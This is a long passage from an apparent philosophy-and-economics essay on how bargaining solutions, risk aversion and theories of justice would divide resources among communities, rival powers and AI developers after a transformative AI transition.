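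In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) make a related argument about an imaginary parliament with delegates for each moral theory. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This voting rule helps prevent a tyranny of the majority, because even a small group of delegates has some chance of deciding the result and can trade its votes for concessions.

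The lottery also doesn't require a common scale of utility, because Nash's solution is scale invariant and rescaling a party's utilities rescales the value of its fallback by the same factor. A community therefore can't get more by insisting that its cause is a million times more important than everyone else's. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this resistance to extreme claims a virtue of bargaining, though a community can still benefit from wanting outcomes that others abhor.

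The most basic objection is that choosing the weights raises the same question of fairness that the lottery was supposed to settle. With linear values, choosing the weights is the same as choosing the shares. Weighting by population, weighting communities equally and weighting by credence could each give a different division, and the bargaining theory does not determine which to use. Credences are a natural choice for one person weighing moral theories, but rival communities may each be almost certain that their own view is right. To weight by population, they would also have to agree on whom to count.

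Powerful parties may have no selfish reason to accept the lottery either. Suppose the first of the three communities has a 90 per cent chance of taking control by force and would otherwise get nothing. With its square-root utility, that chance is worth 81 guaranteed units, so it would reject the 47.8 units it gets under the lottery. It would accept them only if its chance of winning were below about 69 per cent.

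## How risk aversion and satiable values affect a party's share

In the race between the US and China, both powers were equally afraid of losing, so their caution barely moved Nash's division away from their odds of winning. The result is different when one party is more cautious. In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a party does better under Nash's solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate this theorem and a matching one for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

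One party is more risk-averse than another if it turns down every gamble that the other turns down, and some that the other would accept. Its certainty equivalents are therefore lower.

### A cautious party against a risk-neutral one

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. A is risk-neutral, and B's utility is the square root of its units. If A receives *a* units, Nash's solution maximises

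a × √(100 − a),

which gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. Kıbrıs gets the same two-thirds to one-third division in a version of the tariff example where only one side is risk-averse.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its highest possible utility, so A's share of the resources, *x*, satisfies x = √(1 − x). A gets 61.8 units and B gets 38.2.

B gets less because it is less willing to risk a breakdown in the talks. With 50 units each, A would accept a risk of almost 2 per cent that the talks fail in return for one more unit, but B would accept only about 1 per cent. When A has 66.7 units and B has 33.3, both would accept about 1.5 per cent. Nash's solution is the division at which both parties are equally willing to risk a breakdown for a little more.

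The same reasoning explains the general theorem. If B becomes more risk-averse, an extra unit increases its utility by a smaller proportion, so moving units from B to A raises the product of their gains. If B's utility were the tenth root of its units instead of the square root, B would get only 9 units.

Caution also reduces B's share in Rubinstein's alternating-offers game if the talks might collapse. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse after each rejected offer, A gets 67 units when it moves first. In *Risk Aversion and the Relationship between Nash's Solution and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, Roth (1989) explains how the two models' results about risk are connected.

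Rausser and Simon argue that bargaining theorists have read too much into the theorem. Under Nash's solution, a party is weaker if it is averse to gambles that include bad outcomes, especially a breakdown of the talks. Its attitude to gambles between good agreements makes no difference.

A party with satiable values may desperately want an agreement but hardly care which one. Suppose B gets 90 per cent of its possible utility from the first 10 units and the other 10 per cent from the remaining 90, at a steady rate. B is then risk-neutral about any gamble that leaves it with at least 10 units, whereas a party with square-root utility is risk-averse about every gamble. Yet against a risk-neutral A, B gets only 10 units under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, far less than the party with square-root utility would get.

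### When the agreement is a gamble

The theorem concerns the division of things the parties will certainly receive. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found an exception when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. A more risk-averse party may then need better terms before it will sign.

For example, suppose B owns 16 units and A owns nothing. If B puts its 16 units into a joint project, the project could produce 100 units for them to divide. If the project is certain to work, caution costs B about 5 units under Nash's solution. If it has an even chance of producing nothing, caution gains B about 15 units when the project works:

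| Project | B's share of the 100 units if risk-neutral | B's share with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to work | 58 | 52.7 |
| Even chance of working | 66 | 81.5 |

In the risky case, a risk-neutral B would need at least 32 units from a successful project to accept the risk of losing everything. With square-root utility, B would need at least 64, so A has to offer more. The extra units mostly compensate B for the risk. B values its even chance of 81.5 units the same as 20.4 guaranteed units, only 4.4 more than the 16 it started with.

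A country with a secure position might similarly demand a large share before joining a risky AI project with a rival. But it has this advantage only if it can refuse and keep what it has. If refusing would start a race it might lose, its fallback is also risky, and its risk aversion makes that fallback less valuable to it.

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* provides some experimental evidence that taking on risk can improve a party's terms. In its laboratory negotiations, one side bore the risk by taking whatever remained after the other side had been paid. Contrary to the theory, the less risk-averse subjects were better at using this advantage.

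### Satiable values

A party with *satiable values* needs only a modest amount of resources to get almost everything it wants. Like a risk-averse party, it would give up a small chance of enormous wealth for a modest guaranteed amount. But it might have no use for more than the 33.3 units that a party with square-root utility gets under Nash's solution. The party with square-root utility still wants all 100 units, because 33.3 give it only 58 per cent of its maximum utility.

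Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A's utility is linear, while B's rises steadily up to 10 units and then stops. If both parties' fallbacks are worth zero, Nash's solution gives A 90 units and B 10, which is everything B wants. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B slightly less, about 9.1 units, because it requires both parties to fall short of their best possible outcomes by the same fraction.

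If the alternative is a race in which each party has an even chance of winning everything, A will demand at least 50 units. B will accept anything above 5, because an even chance of full satisfaction is worth as much to it as 5 of the 10 units it needs. Nash's solution still gives A 90 units and B 10.

B does worse if it is unlikely to win. If its chance of winning is *w*, its fallback is worth 10*w* units and A's is worth 100(1 − *w*). Nash's solution then gives B 55*w* units, up to a maximum of 10. B therefore gets all it wants if its chance of winning is at least about 18 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it gets 5.5 units, just over half of what it wants.

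These figures assume that A would get nothing if B won the race. If B would instead give A the 90 units it didn't need, A's fallback at even odds would rise from 50 to 95 units. The only deal both would accept would then give B 5 units, half its share under the original assumption.

### Whether a small share is a weakness

B does well by its own values under the 90/10 division, since it gets 100 per cent of the value it could have had, while A gets 90 per cent. If two parties with linear values split 100 units equally and neither valued what the other did with its share, each would get only 50 per cent. Giving B another 40 units would make A much worse off without benefiting B. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should aim to bring about a near-best future for many satiable views, and that this could take very few resources on a cosmic scale.

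However, if B later finds that it needs 20 units, it will have only half of that. B could account for this possibility before the talks, but Nash's solution might still not give it any extra units. With fallbacks of zero, the solution still gives B 10 units if there is a one-in-five chance that it will need 20, but gives it 20 if the chance is one in four.

Later claims by others are also harder for B to absorb. Suppose a group excluded from the talks wins 4 units, and A and B each have to provide half. A loses about 2 per cent of what it has, but B loses 20 per cent. B might also be unable to defend its 10 units if A, with nine times as many, decided to break the agreement.

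B's wants could also grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that very rich people may turn to whatever preferences are hardest to satisfy, and that reflection with the help of superintelligence may lead more people to adopt linear values. They point out that the timing of a bargain can therefore matter, because people who would settle for a modest amount now might want much more once they were rich.

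Suppose each of B's first 10 units is worth 1 to it and every further unit is worth 0.05. If A and B bargain over all 100 units with fallbacks of zero, Nash's solution still gives B 10. But if B already securely owns 10 units and they bargain over the other 90, each gets 45 of them, leaving B with 55 in total. B's weak desire for further units no longer reduces its share once its most important wants are secure, because Nash's solution does not depend on the scale of B's utility. B would therefore want to secure its basic needs before negotiating over the rest, while A would want to settle everything together.

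Some values that look satiable may not be. A community might think there is a limit to how much value the whole universe can contain. But if the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that each extra galaxy would count almost as much as the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such a view is linear in practice, so a community that held it would bargain like A.

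Other communities might need few resources to create what they value but care greatly about harm anywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view that counts good and bad things separately, gives them equal weight, and regards a good society around one star as at least half of the best possible outcome. If a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars devoted one part in 10^22 of its resources to something bad, that would add up to a whole star system of bad things, enough to cancel at least half of the value the future could have had. If B held this view, its 10 units would not be enough unless the agreement also limited what A could do with the other 90.

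### Hiding one's preferences

If B's share depends on its utility function, B may gain by misrepresenting it. With square-root utility, B would get 33.3 units from a risk-neutral A, but it would get 50 if it convinced everyone that it was risk-neutral too. Two risk-averse parties that both claimed to be risk-neutral would also divide the units equally.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed a game in which two parties share several goods and each chooses what utility function to declare. The parties can lose more by misrepresenting their utilities when there are several goods than when there is one, because they may miss a chance to give each good to the party that values it more.

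If honesty already gets a satiable B everything it wants, B's only reason to lie is to build up a reserve. But if B has only a 10 per cent chance of winning the race, honesty gets it 5.5 units. If B claims to have linear values, its fallback appears to be 10 units and A's is 90. The only division that A then expects B to accept gives B the full 10. The lie is dangerous because the surplus seems to disappear, leaving A with no selfish reason to prefer a deal to a race.

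Satiable values may also be hard to hide. A community that has spent years explaining its vision of a good future can't easily claim that it wants as many galaxies as possible. If it did convince others, it might end up with resources it had no use for.

In a 1985 model studied by Osborne, each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in, without knowing how risk-averse the other is. A party in this model may do better by appearing more risk-averse than it is, and if it actually becomes more risk-averse, its opponent may do worse. The theorem about Nash's solution is therefore not a reliable guide to bluffing in every kind of negotiation.

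### Appointing a tougher negotiator

B could let someone with different preferences negotiate instead of hiding its own. If a cautious B appointed a risk-neutral agent who wanted B to have as many units as possible, Nash's solution would give B half of the 100 units.

B could also make its agent tougher by changing how it pays them. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024) considers contracts that give the agent a percentage of the proceeds if there is a deal and a bonus if there isn't. The best such contract combines a small percentage with a large bonus. The agent's bargaining skill doesn't affect the choice of contract.

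Suppose A and the agent are both risk-neutral. The agent will receive 2 per cent of B's units after a deal, or 1 unit if the talks fail. Nash's solution maximises

(100 − b) × (0.02b − 1),

where *b* is the number of units that A gives up. This gives *b* = 75, of which the agent keeps 1.5 and B gets 73.5. The agent would reject any deal worth less than 50 units to B, because 2 per cent of 50 is no better than the bonus. The contract has raised B's effective fallback from nothing to 50.

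This works only if A knows about the contract and believes B will not change it during the talks. A can also hire an agent on similar terms. If both agents will reject anything below 60 units, they cannot agree on any division, even though A and B would both be much better off with a deal.

Nations face a similar choice when they appoint negotiators. *Delegation and threat in bargaining* (Segendorff 1998) models two nations that each appoint an agent to negotiate their contributions to a public good. In equilibrium, both choose agents whose preferences differ from their own. If the agents have little authority over what happens when talks break down, both nations still do better than if they set their contributions separately. A nation should therefore be careful about letting a tough negotiator also control what it does if the talks fail.

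### Selling insurance

Parties that differ in risk aversion can also gain from trade, because the less risk-averse party can insure the other in return for more resources on average. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob each have a half share of resources that will total either 200 units or 20, with equal probability. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob's utility is the logarithm of his units.

Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 units if the total is small, and Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if it is large:

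| | Large total | Small total | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | 35.5 |

Bob gives up 11 units on average but prefers the result because he is less likely to end up with very little. Different terms could be even better for him without lowering Annie's average. If she gave him 10 units in the bad case and he gave her 32 in the good case, she would still average 66 and his certainty equivalent would rise to 36.9.

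They still have to bargain over how much Bob gives Annie in return. For 10 units in the bad case, Bob would give up to 50 in the good case, while Annie would accept anything above 10. If she is the only person who can insure him, she can use his caution to demand much more than 10. If several risk-neutral people compete to insure him, the amount should fall towards 10. Bob would then have a certainty equivalent of about 42 units, and he would no longer lose much by being cautious.

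The parties have to make this kind of deal before they know how much there will be, because once Annie and Bob know that the total is 20, Annie has no selfish reason to insure Bob. *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee and Watt, 2011) studies the same basic situation, in which people must agree on how to divide a cake before they know its size.

Enforcing the deal could be difficult. Forethought notes that most common-law courts generally do not let people sign over income from a contract that does not yet exist. If governments later auctioned space resources, people could put some of their present wealth into escrow, which would help the winner buy stars. If governments instead gave everyone a new claim to the stars, present wealth might be tiny by comparison, and the parties would have to rely on promises about property they did not yet own.

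People might also sell their claims for too little. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Someone who thinks 10 units will always be enough could make the same mistake with a claim to galaxies, and might never be able to earn it back.

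Forethought suggests allowing courts or an agreed AI system to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Another possibility is to limit how much people can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim. This would protect Bob from selling nearly everything, but also prevent most of the useful insurance. Annie could promise only 1 of her 10 units in the bad case. At the original exchange rate, Bob would give 3.75 units for it in the good case, and his certainty equivalent would rise by 0.9 units instead of 3.9.

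## Should shares follow power? Justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics. His *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) considers two neighbours who disturb each other with their music, Luke on classical piano and Matthew on jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone, but they rank the two worst outcomes differently. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers both playing to silence.

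| | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

They could take turns, but if they fail to agree, both will play at once. This is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's, so Matthew has a *threat advantage*. He has less to fear from disagreement and can hold out for more of the evenings.

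To put the two men's utilities on a common scale, Braithwaite assumed that each gains equally by switching from the strategy that best protects himself to the one that most restricts the other, while the other goes on protecting himself. On these payoffs, one point of Matthew's utility counts as 1.2 points of Luke's. Braithwaite then considered a contest in which each man tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, much as in the coco value. Each does best to play, whatever the other does, which puts Matthew 1.2 × 1/9, or about 0.13, ahead.

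The recommended division makes both men as well off as possible while keeping this lead. If Luke plays alone on a fraction *z* of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, Luke's utility is 1/2 + z/2 and Matthew's is 1.2 × (1 − 7z/9) on the common scale. Matthew is 0.13 ahead when *z* is 17/43, so Luke gets 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew gets 26. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf 2018) gives 16 and 27, but the payoffs above give 17 and 26.

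Nash's solution favours Matthew far more. Vanderschraaf calculates that it would let Luke play on only one evening in 14. If a landlord banned both instruments whenever the neighbours failed to agree, their preferences would stay the same, but Luke would have less to fear from disagreement than Matthew.

| Rule | Luke's share if failure means noise | Luke's share if failure means silence |
|---|---|---|
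| Nash | 7% | 31% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 36% | 44% |
| Equal gains on Braithwaite's scale | 40% | 60% |

On Braithwaite's scale, the two men exchange shares, even though their talent, their need to practise and their claim to the building have not changed.

The political philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denying that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds noise less than silence, which seems irrelevant to what he deserves. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) cites a later passage in which Rawls extends the objection to whole societies. He held that fair terms must "eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time", including those that come from political power, wealth and natural endowments.

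In *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter* (1979), the philosopher Brian Barry argued that Braithwaite and his rivals all distribute utility when they should distribute opportunity. If the neighbours have equal claims to use their rooms, one could give them equal chances to play regardless of how much each enjoys it. Applied to the long-term future, this approach would divide access to stars or energy and let each party decide what to do with its share.

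### Stability and the size of the shares

Those who think shares should follow power can reply that an agreement is no use if the strong refuse to keep it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agreement about the long-term future is worth making only if it is stable.
2. It is stable only if each party does at least as well as it would without the agreement.
3. Each party must therefore get at least its fallback.
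4. Stronger parties have better fallbacks.
5. Shares should therefore follow power.

The first four steps establish only a minimum for each party. If there are 100 units to divide, and without an agreement A would get 20 and B nothing, then an equal division gives A more than its minimum, and so does 25 for A and 75 for B. If A's fallback is 80 instead, an equal division would not be stable, but 81 for A and 19 for B could be. Nash's solution would give A 90. Stability cannot justify the extra nine units, because A would have kept the agreement without them.

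The range of stable divisions can be very wide. In Forethought's model of a race for 10,000 units, a United States with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept any share above about 16 per cent. Nash's solution would give it 78.5 per cent. Both an equal division and Nash's division are stable at those odds, so a preference between them has to rest on something other than stability. At 99 per cent, the minimum share rises to about 91 per cent, and the United States would need some further motive to accept an equal division.

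The argument is strongest when a deal creates no surplus, as when both powers have linear values and a race would destroy nothing. Bargaining power then determines the whole division, at least if the parties act only from self-interest.

A might claim half of any surplus on the ground that B can't have any of it without A's consent, and B can say the same about A. This is a reason to treat their contributions to the surplus alike, but it does not show that A is entitled to its fallback, which might be stolen.

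The second step is also open to question. A party may keep an unfavourable agreement because it thinks the terms are just, or because a court or an army would punish it for breaking them. Stability therefore depends on how well a party could do by breaking the agreement later, which may differ from its fallback when it signed.

### Gauthier's limits on self-interest

Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) distinguishes *justice as mutual advantage* from *justice as impartiality*. On the first view, just terms are those that self-interested parties would accept given what they would get without an agreement. On the second, they are those that people could accept from a standpoint that ignores bargaining strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between Hobbesian contractarians, such as David Gauthier, and Kantian contractualists, such as Rawls. The contractualists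 hold that people are committed to justifying moral standards to one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* mentions scepticism about moral reasons as one motive for starting from self-interest. If someone doubts that such reasons exist, the only way to persuade them may be to show that fair terms would serve their own aims.

Gauthier tried to do this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His rule for dividing the surplus is *minimax relative concession*. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

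(ideal − agreed utility) / (ideal − fallback).

The parties should choose the outcome at which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible.

For two parties, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so A and B still get 60 and 40 of the 100 units when their fallbacks are 20 and zero. If noise is the musicians' fallback, Luke plays on four evenings in 11 under this rule, and each musician gives up about 32 per cent of his possible gain. Vanderschraaf notes that Gauthier later preferred a closely related principle, maximin proportionate gain, which maximises the smallest fraction of their possible gain that any party receives.

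With more parties, Gauthier's rule has a strength and a weakness that matter for a settlement meant to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that under this rule, a new claimant never makes some existing parties better off and others worse off, as can happen under Nash's solution. But a subgroup that applied Gauthier's rule again to its own combined share might get a different division and reopen the terms, a problem Nash's solution avoids.

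Gauthier restricted which fallbacks could serve as starting points. His *Lockean proviso*, named after the philosopher John Locke, forbids people to improve their own position by worsening someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid worsening their own. Parties must enter the bargain without anything they gained by violating the proviso. If A took its 20 units from B, the starting point becomes 0 for A and 20 for B, so A's share falls from 60 to 40 and B's rises from 40 to 60.

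The proviso would have a large effect on a race for control. In Forethought's model, each power begins with 10 units and the loser ends up with one, so the winner gains by making the loser worse off. If we exclude that gain and assume that each power would otherwise keep its 10 units, the powers start as equals. Gauthier's rule then gives each 5,000 units, even if one has a 99 per cent chance of winning.

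The proviso rules out conquest but still rewards the party that is better at using what nobody owns. Suppose A could peacefully settle 60 of 100 unclaimed units, while B has no spacecraft and could settle none. If settling them does not make B worse off, A starts with 60 and ends with 80.

Applying it also requires a baseline. If the baseline is living alone, each musician makes the other worse off, because each could otherwise play every evening in peace. No timetable can give both men that much, so they would have no surplus to divide. Two civilisations that want the same galaxies would have the same problem.

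It is also unclear why a powerful party would accept the proviso. Gauthier argued that people who willingly keep terms based on coercion invite more coercion, so rational people would resist such terms when they could. That gives A a reason to restrain itself if it needs B's willing cooperation for a long time. A party with complete and lasting control might not need that cooperation.

### Binmore's evolved norms

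The economist Ken Binmore accepted that an agreement must be stable, but denied that a moral limit on fallbacks could restrain the powerful. No outside authority enforces a society's basic terms, so each group must have its own reason to keep them. *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) treats fairness as a set of evolved customs for choosing among many stable arrangements.

People in Binmore's theory compare benefits through *empathetic preferences*, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in a different one. Someone might prefer being Luke with 20 evenings to being Matthew with 15. If people share these preferences, they have a common scale and can look for terms that give everyone equal gains on it.

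The scale used to compare utilities may come to reflect power. On the earlier frontier where A loses two points of utility for each point B gains, doubling B's scale made the egalitarian solution coincide with Nash's. Custom could have the same effect if people gradually came to count one of B's points as worth two of A's. Binmore thought that social evolution would push comparisons in this direction. People would still call the result fair, although they could have got the same result by bargaining without any idea of fairness.

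A model by Brian Skyrms gives some support to the claim that repeated dealings can produce norms of equality. Members of a large population meet in pairs, and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of a good. They get what they claim if the two claims add up to no more than the whole good, and nothing otherwise. More successful strategies spread. People who claim two thirds get something only when they meet someone who claims a third. In a rerun of the model from 200 random starting points, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most populations ended up with everyone claiming half. When people were somewhat more likely to meet others who made the same claim, all the populations did.

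But everyone in this model has the same fallback, and nobody can revise a claim after seeing another person's. The model helps explain why people in equal positions might settle on equal shares, but it does not show that people in unequal positions would, or that anyone who could safely take more should settle for half.

Vanderschraaf simulated people learning from repeated experience in a wider range of problems, including Braithwaite's. He argues that they could come to see both equal shares and equal gains as natural conventions, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. An equal-gains convention would still favour the stronger party if gains were measured from unequal fallbacks.

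### Harsanyi, Rawls and a fixed stock of resources

Impartial theories try to remove power from the agreement. They often use a *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose the terms without knowing which position they will occupy. Since they don't know whether they will be strong or weak, they can't use a strong fallback to demand more.

The economist John Harsanyi (1955) argued that someone behind the veil should treat every position as equally likely and maximise expected utility. If every arrangement has the same number of people, this means choosing the one with the highest average utility. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would instead use the *maximin* rule, which selects the arrangement whose worst-off position is best, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities and could not accept some of the possible losses.

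These rules can divide a fixed stock in opposite ways. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and we can compare their utilities. B's utility is the square root of the number of units it receives, and A gets twice as much utility as B from the same number of units.

| What the parties choose behind the veil | Units to A | Units to B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 80 | 20 |
| Highest utility for the worse-off party | 20 | 80 |
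| Most resources for the party with fewer | 50 | 50 |

Harsanyi's rule favours A because A turns resources into utility more efficiently. Maximin in utility favours B because B needs more resources to reach the same utility. Rawls measured people's positions by goods such as income and wealth, not by utility, so the last row is closest to his view. All three divisions stay the same if A's fallback rises from nothing to 80.

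Rawls did not always require equality. His *difference principle* permits inequalities in income and wealth that benefit the least advantaged, with equal division as the benchmark. Suppose that rewarding A more heavily would lead it to produce more for everyone:

| Arrangement | Units to A | Units to B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Moderate reward for A | 80 | 55 |
| Large reward for A | 120 | 52 |

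The difference principle selects the moderate reward, because B does best there. If utility rises in step with resources, Harsanyi's rule selects the large reward, which gives the highest average utility. In the passages that Otsuka discusses, Rawls contrasts his benchmark with measuring everyone's gains from an unjust present. A country that held 90 of 100 units could not defend its holdings by showing that the other country would gain a little from a deal.

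Giving one party more stars does not increase the total number, so the difference principle comes close to requiring equal shares of raw cosmic resources. An argument for inequality would have to show that a party with more than an equal share would use it in a way that also left the others better off. That might be true if the party could build technology the others lacked, but wanting more galaxies for itself would not be enough.

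Vanderschraaf reports that Harsanyi considered comparisons between people's utilities crucial to moral judgement but doubted that they should directly affect the solution of a bargaining problem. Unlike Braithwaite, Harsanyi did not regard bargaining theory as a proper tool for analysing fair division.

### Why a certain winner would comply

Defenders of mutual advantage can object that a party certain to win has no reason to accept impartial terms. If the US could take all 10,000 units without risk, accepting half would leave it worse off than refusing. That it might have been in China's position does not change what it can now take.

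Thomas Hobbes discussed a version of this problem in 1651. His character the Foole claims that it can be reasonable to break a covenant after the other side has done its part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Foole's reasoning also harms people who reject it. If Claudia must act first and suspects that Laura will break her promise, Claudia may refuse to act, and both would lose the benefits of cooperation.

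Gauthier's answer was *constrained maximisation*. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes this as people's disposition to cooperate with other cooperators even when defecting would benefit them more. People may serve their aims best by reasoning in a way that does not seek the greatest advantage at every decision.

Forethought's model illustrates what such a disposition could be worth. At even odds, racing has an expected utility of 2 for each power, while a guaranteed 5,000 units has a utility of about 3.7. Breaking the deal after winning control would raise this only to 4. A power that its rival could recognize as trustworthy would therefore gain 1.7 by getting the deal and give up at most 0.3 by keeping it, whereas a power that its rival expected to cheat would have to race.

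This works only if others can recognise the disposition before they sign, and it cannot persuade a party that was certain to win from the beginning, because that party never needed anyone's trust. In that case, justice as mutual advantage solves the problem of compliance by requiring no restraint from the winner, whereas an impartial theory can at least explain why taking everything would be unjust.

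The impartial view still faces a reasonable challenge. If morality is supposed to benefit everyone, its terms must leave the strong better off too, which seems to require considering what they could get alone. An impartialist can answer that fair terms need only be acceptable to people who care about justifying themselves to others. That leaves open how much self-interest this concern can outweigh.

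With Forethought's utilities, a moderate concern for fairness could be enough to persuade a party that is certain to win to give up half its resources. Going from 10,000 units to 5,000 would lower its utility by 0.3 points, the same as going from 20 to 10. With linear values, it would be giving up half of everything it cares about. Whatever the moral justification for impartial terms, they are therefore easier to obtain from parties that have little use for a second 5,000 units.

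### Shared uncertainty as a partial veil

A party that will later be certain to win may not know this yet. Forethought suggests that shared uncertainty before the AI transition could work somewhat like a veil of ignorance. Parties that don't know how they will fare have a reason to choose terms that protect them in every outcome. Once they know, the result will depend more on their fallbacks. Forethought sees this as a reason to make deals early, in addition to the surplus that delay might destroy. It calls the approach to the transition "plausibly the last period of deep shared ignorance" about such lasting outcomes.

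Suppose the US and China, both with log utility, negotiate a treaty that divides 10,000 units between "the winner" and "the loser" without naming either country. Both would prefer an equal split only if neither had reason to think it was more likely to win. If the US has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would prefer to reserve 8,000 units for the winner, while China would prefer to reserve 8,000 for the loser.

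Forethought acknowledges that the veil is only partial and that philosophers dispute whether Harsanyi's result is utilitarian without comparisons between people's utilities. In practice, treaties can also name countries, and at even odds the US would still prefer 6,000 units for itself to 5,000. An equal division would then result from equal fallbacks, not from the US being unable to tell which country it is.

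The powers also know what they value. A community that wants only 10 units knows it will not later want 10,000, and a party with linear values may have no reason to seek protection.

Uncertainty about who will win a race also doesn't remove the advantages that brought the parties to it. The US and China might have even odds because both have accumulated wealth, chip supplies and weapons, the kinds of historical advantage that Rawls wanted to exclude. A country with no chance of winning can't offer either power insurance against losing, and neither has to consider the possibility of being in that country's place, as they would behind a complete veil of ignorance.

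## Do the builders of transformative AI deserve a larger share?

A firm that builds the decisive AI system might claim more than an equal share without appealing to its power, by arguing that its work greatly increased what there is to divide. This argument conflates several claims: that the firm owns what it made, that it deserves a reward for its effort or skill, that it has a right to the value it contributed, and that it needs the prospect of a large share before it will do the work. One of these can be true while the others are false. Someone can own an inherited factory without having worked there, and an inventor can work for years but contribute little because a rival would have finished the same thing the next day.

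### Owning what one makes

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people can come to own unclaimed things by mixing their labour with them, provided they leave enough of equal quality for others. It is unclear how far such ownership extends. Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea would make the sea his or only waste the juice. A similar difficulty arises if a firm's AI system guides spacecraft to a distant galaxy. The firm's labour went into the system and not into the stars, just as the shipwrights who built Columbus's ships worked on the ships and did not come to own the Americas.

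Labour does not explain who owns an AI system. Engineers write the code, but their contracts give it to the firm, and so indirectly to shareholders who may not have written any of it. These contracts can transfer only rights the engineers had, so if building AI gave the engineers no right to other galaxies, the shareholders cannot have acquired such a right from them.

The firm has a better claim to the system itself and to what others willingly pay to use it. Suppose the system costs 2 units to build and run, and lets its users settle stars worth 100 units. If a rival sells a similar system, competition should push the price towards 2. Without a rival, the firm could charge nearly 100, because its customers have no alternative. Gauthier's proviso might allow this, since the customers are no worse off than if the firm had never existed. But that price reflects the firm's bargaining power,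 so anyone who denies that shares should depend on bargaining power needs a further reason to accept the price.

### Effort, skill and luck

If people deserve rewards for effort, the rewards should bear some relation to how hard they worked. Suppose 10,000 people build the system and receive half of the long-term future, while 8 billion others share the other half. Each builder then gets about 800,000 times as much as anyone else. Some builders may work twice as hard as a nurse or a farmer, but not 800,000 times as hard.

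Skill varies more than effort does, and a few researchers might achieve what thousands of others could not. But what they achieve also depends on luck. An equally talented engineer born in 1900 could not have built a modern AI system, because the chips and the data did not exist. In a close race, one developer might win because its chips arrived on time.

The builders also rely on knowledge they inherited. *Democratising AI* (2023) defends sharing the profits of AI partly as a way to acknowledge the labour and creativity of the people who, over centuries, produced what is now training data. This counts against crediting the builders with the whole value of the result. They may still deserve credit for what they add, just as scientists do, though every scientist uses earlier work.

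Investors in AI could lose everything they put in, and people who take risks often expect a reward. But an AI project can also endanger people who never agreed to take part. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) objects to a future in which a handful of firms receive enormous profits, partly on the grounds that humanity at large will have borne the risk of developing AI.

We can estimate how much compensation people outside the firm would need for this risk. Suppose they have 20 units in total, and the project will either raise the world's total to 120 or kill everyone, which we count as zero units. Let the outsiders' utility be the square root of their units. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, they need at least 24.7 of the 120 units after a success to be as well off in expectation as before. If it is 50 per cent, they need at least 80. These amounts only make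 up for the danger and give the outsiders no part of the gain. The firm would also have to promise this compensation in advance, because nobody would be alive to receive it after a disaster.

By the same reasoning, a firm that gave up its lead to make its system safer would have a better claim to a reward than one that gambled and won.

### Experiments on earned claims

Most people seem to think that a person can earn a larger share. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, followed up an earlier experiment in which the winner of a coin toss could either take $12 and leave the other person with nothing, or agree with them on how to divide $14. Nash's solution splits the extra $2 equally, giving the winner $13 and the loser $1. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, report that all 12 pairs split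 the money equally, so each winner took $5 less than they could have had for certain.

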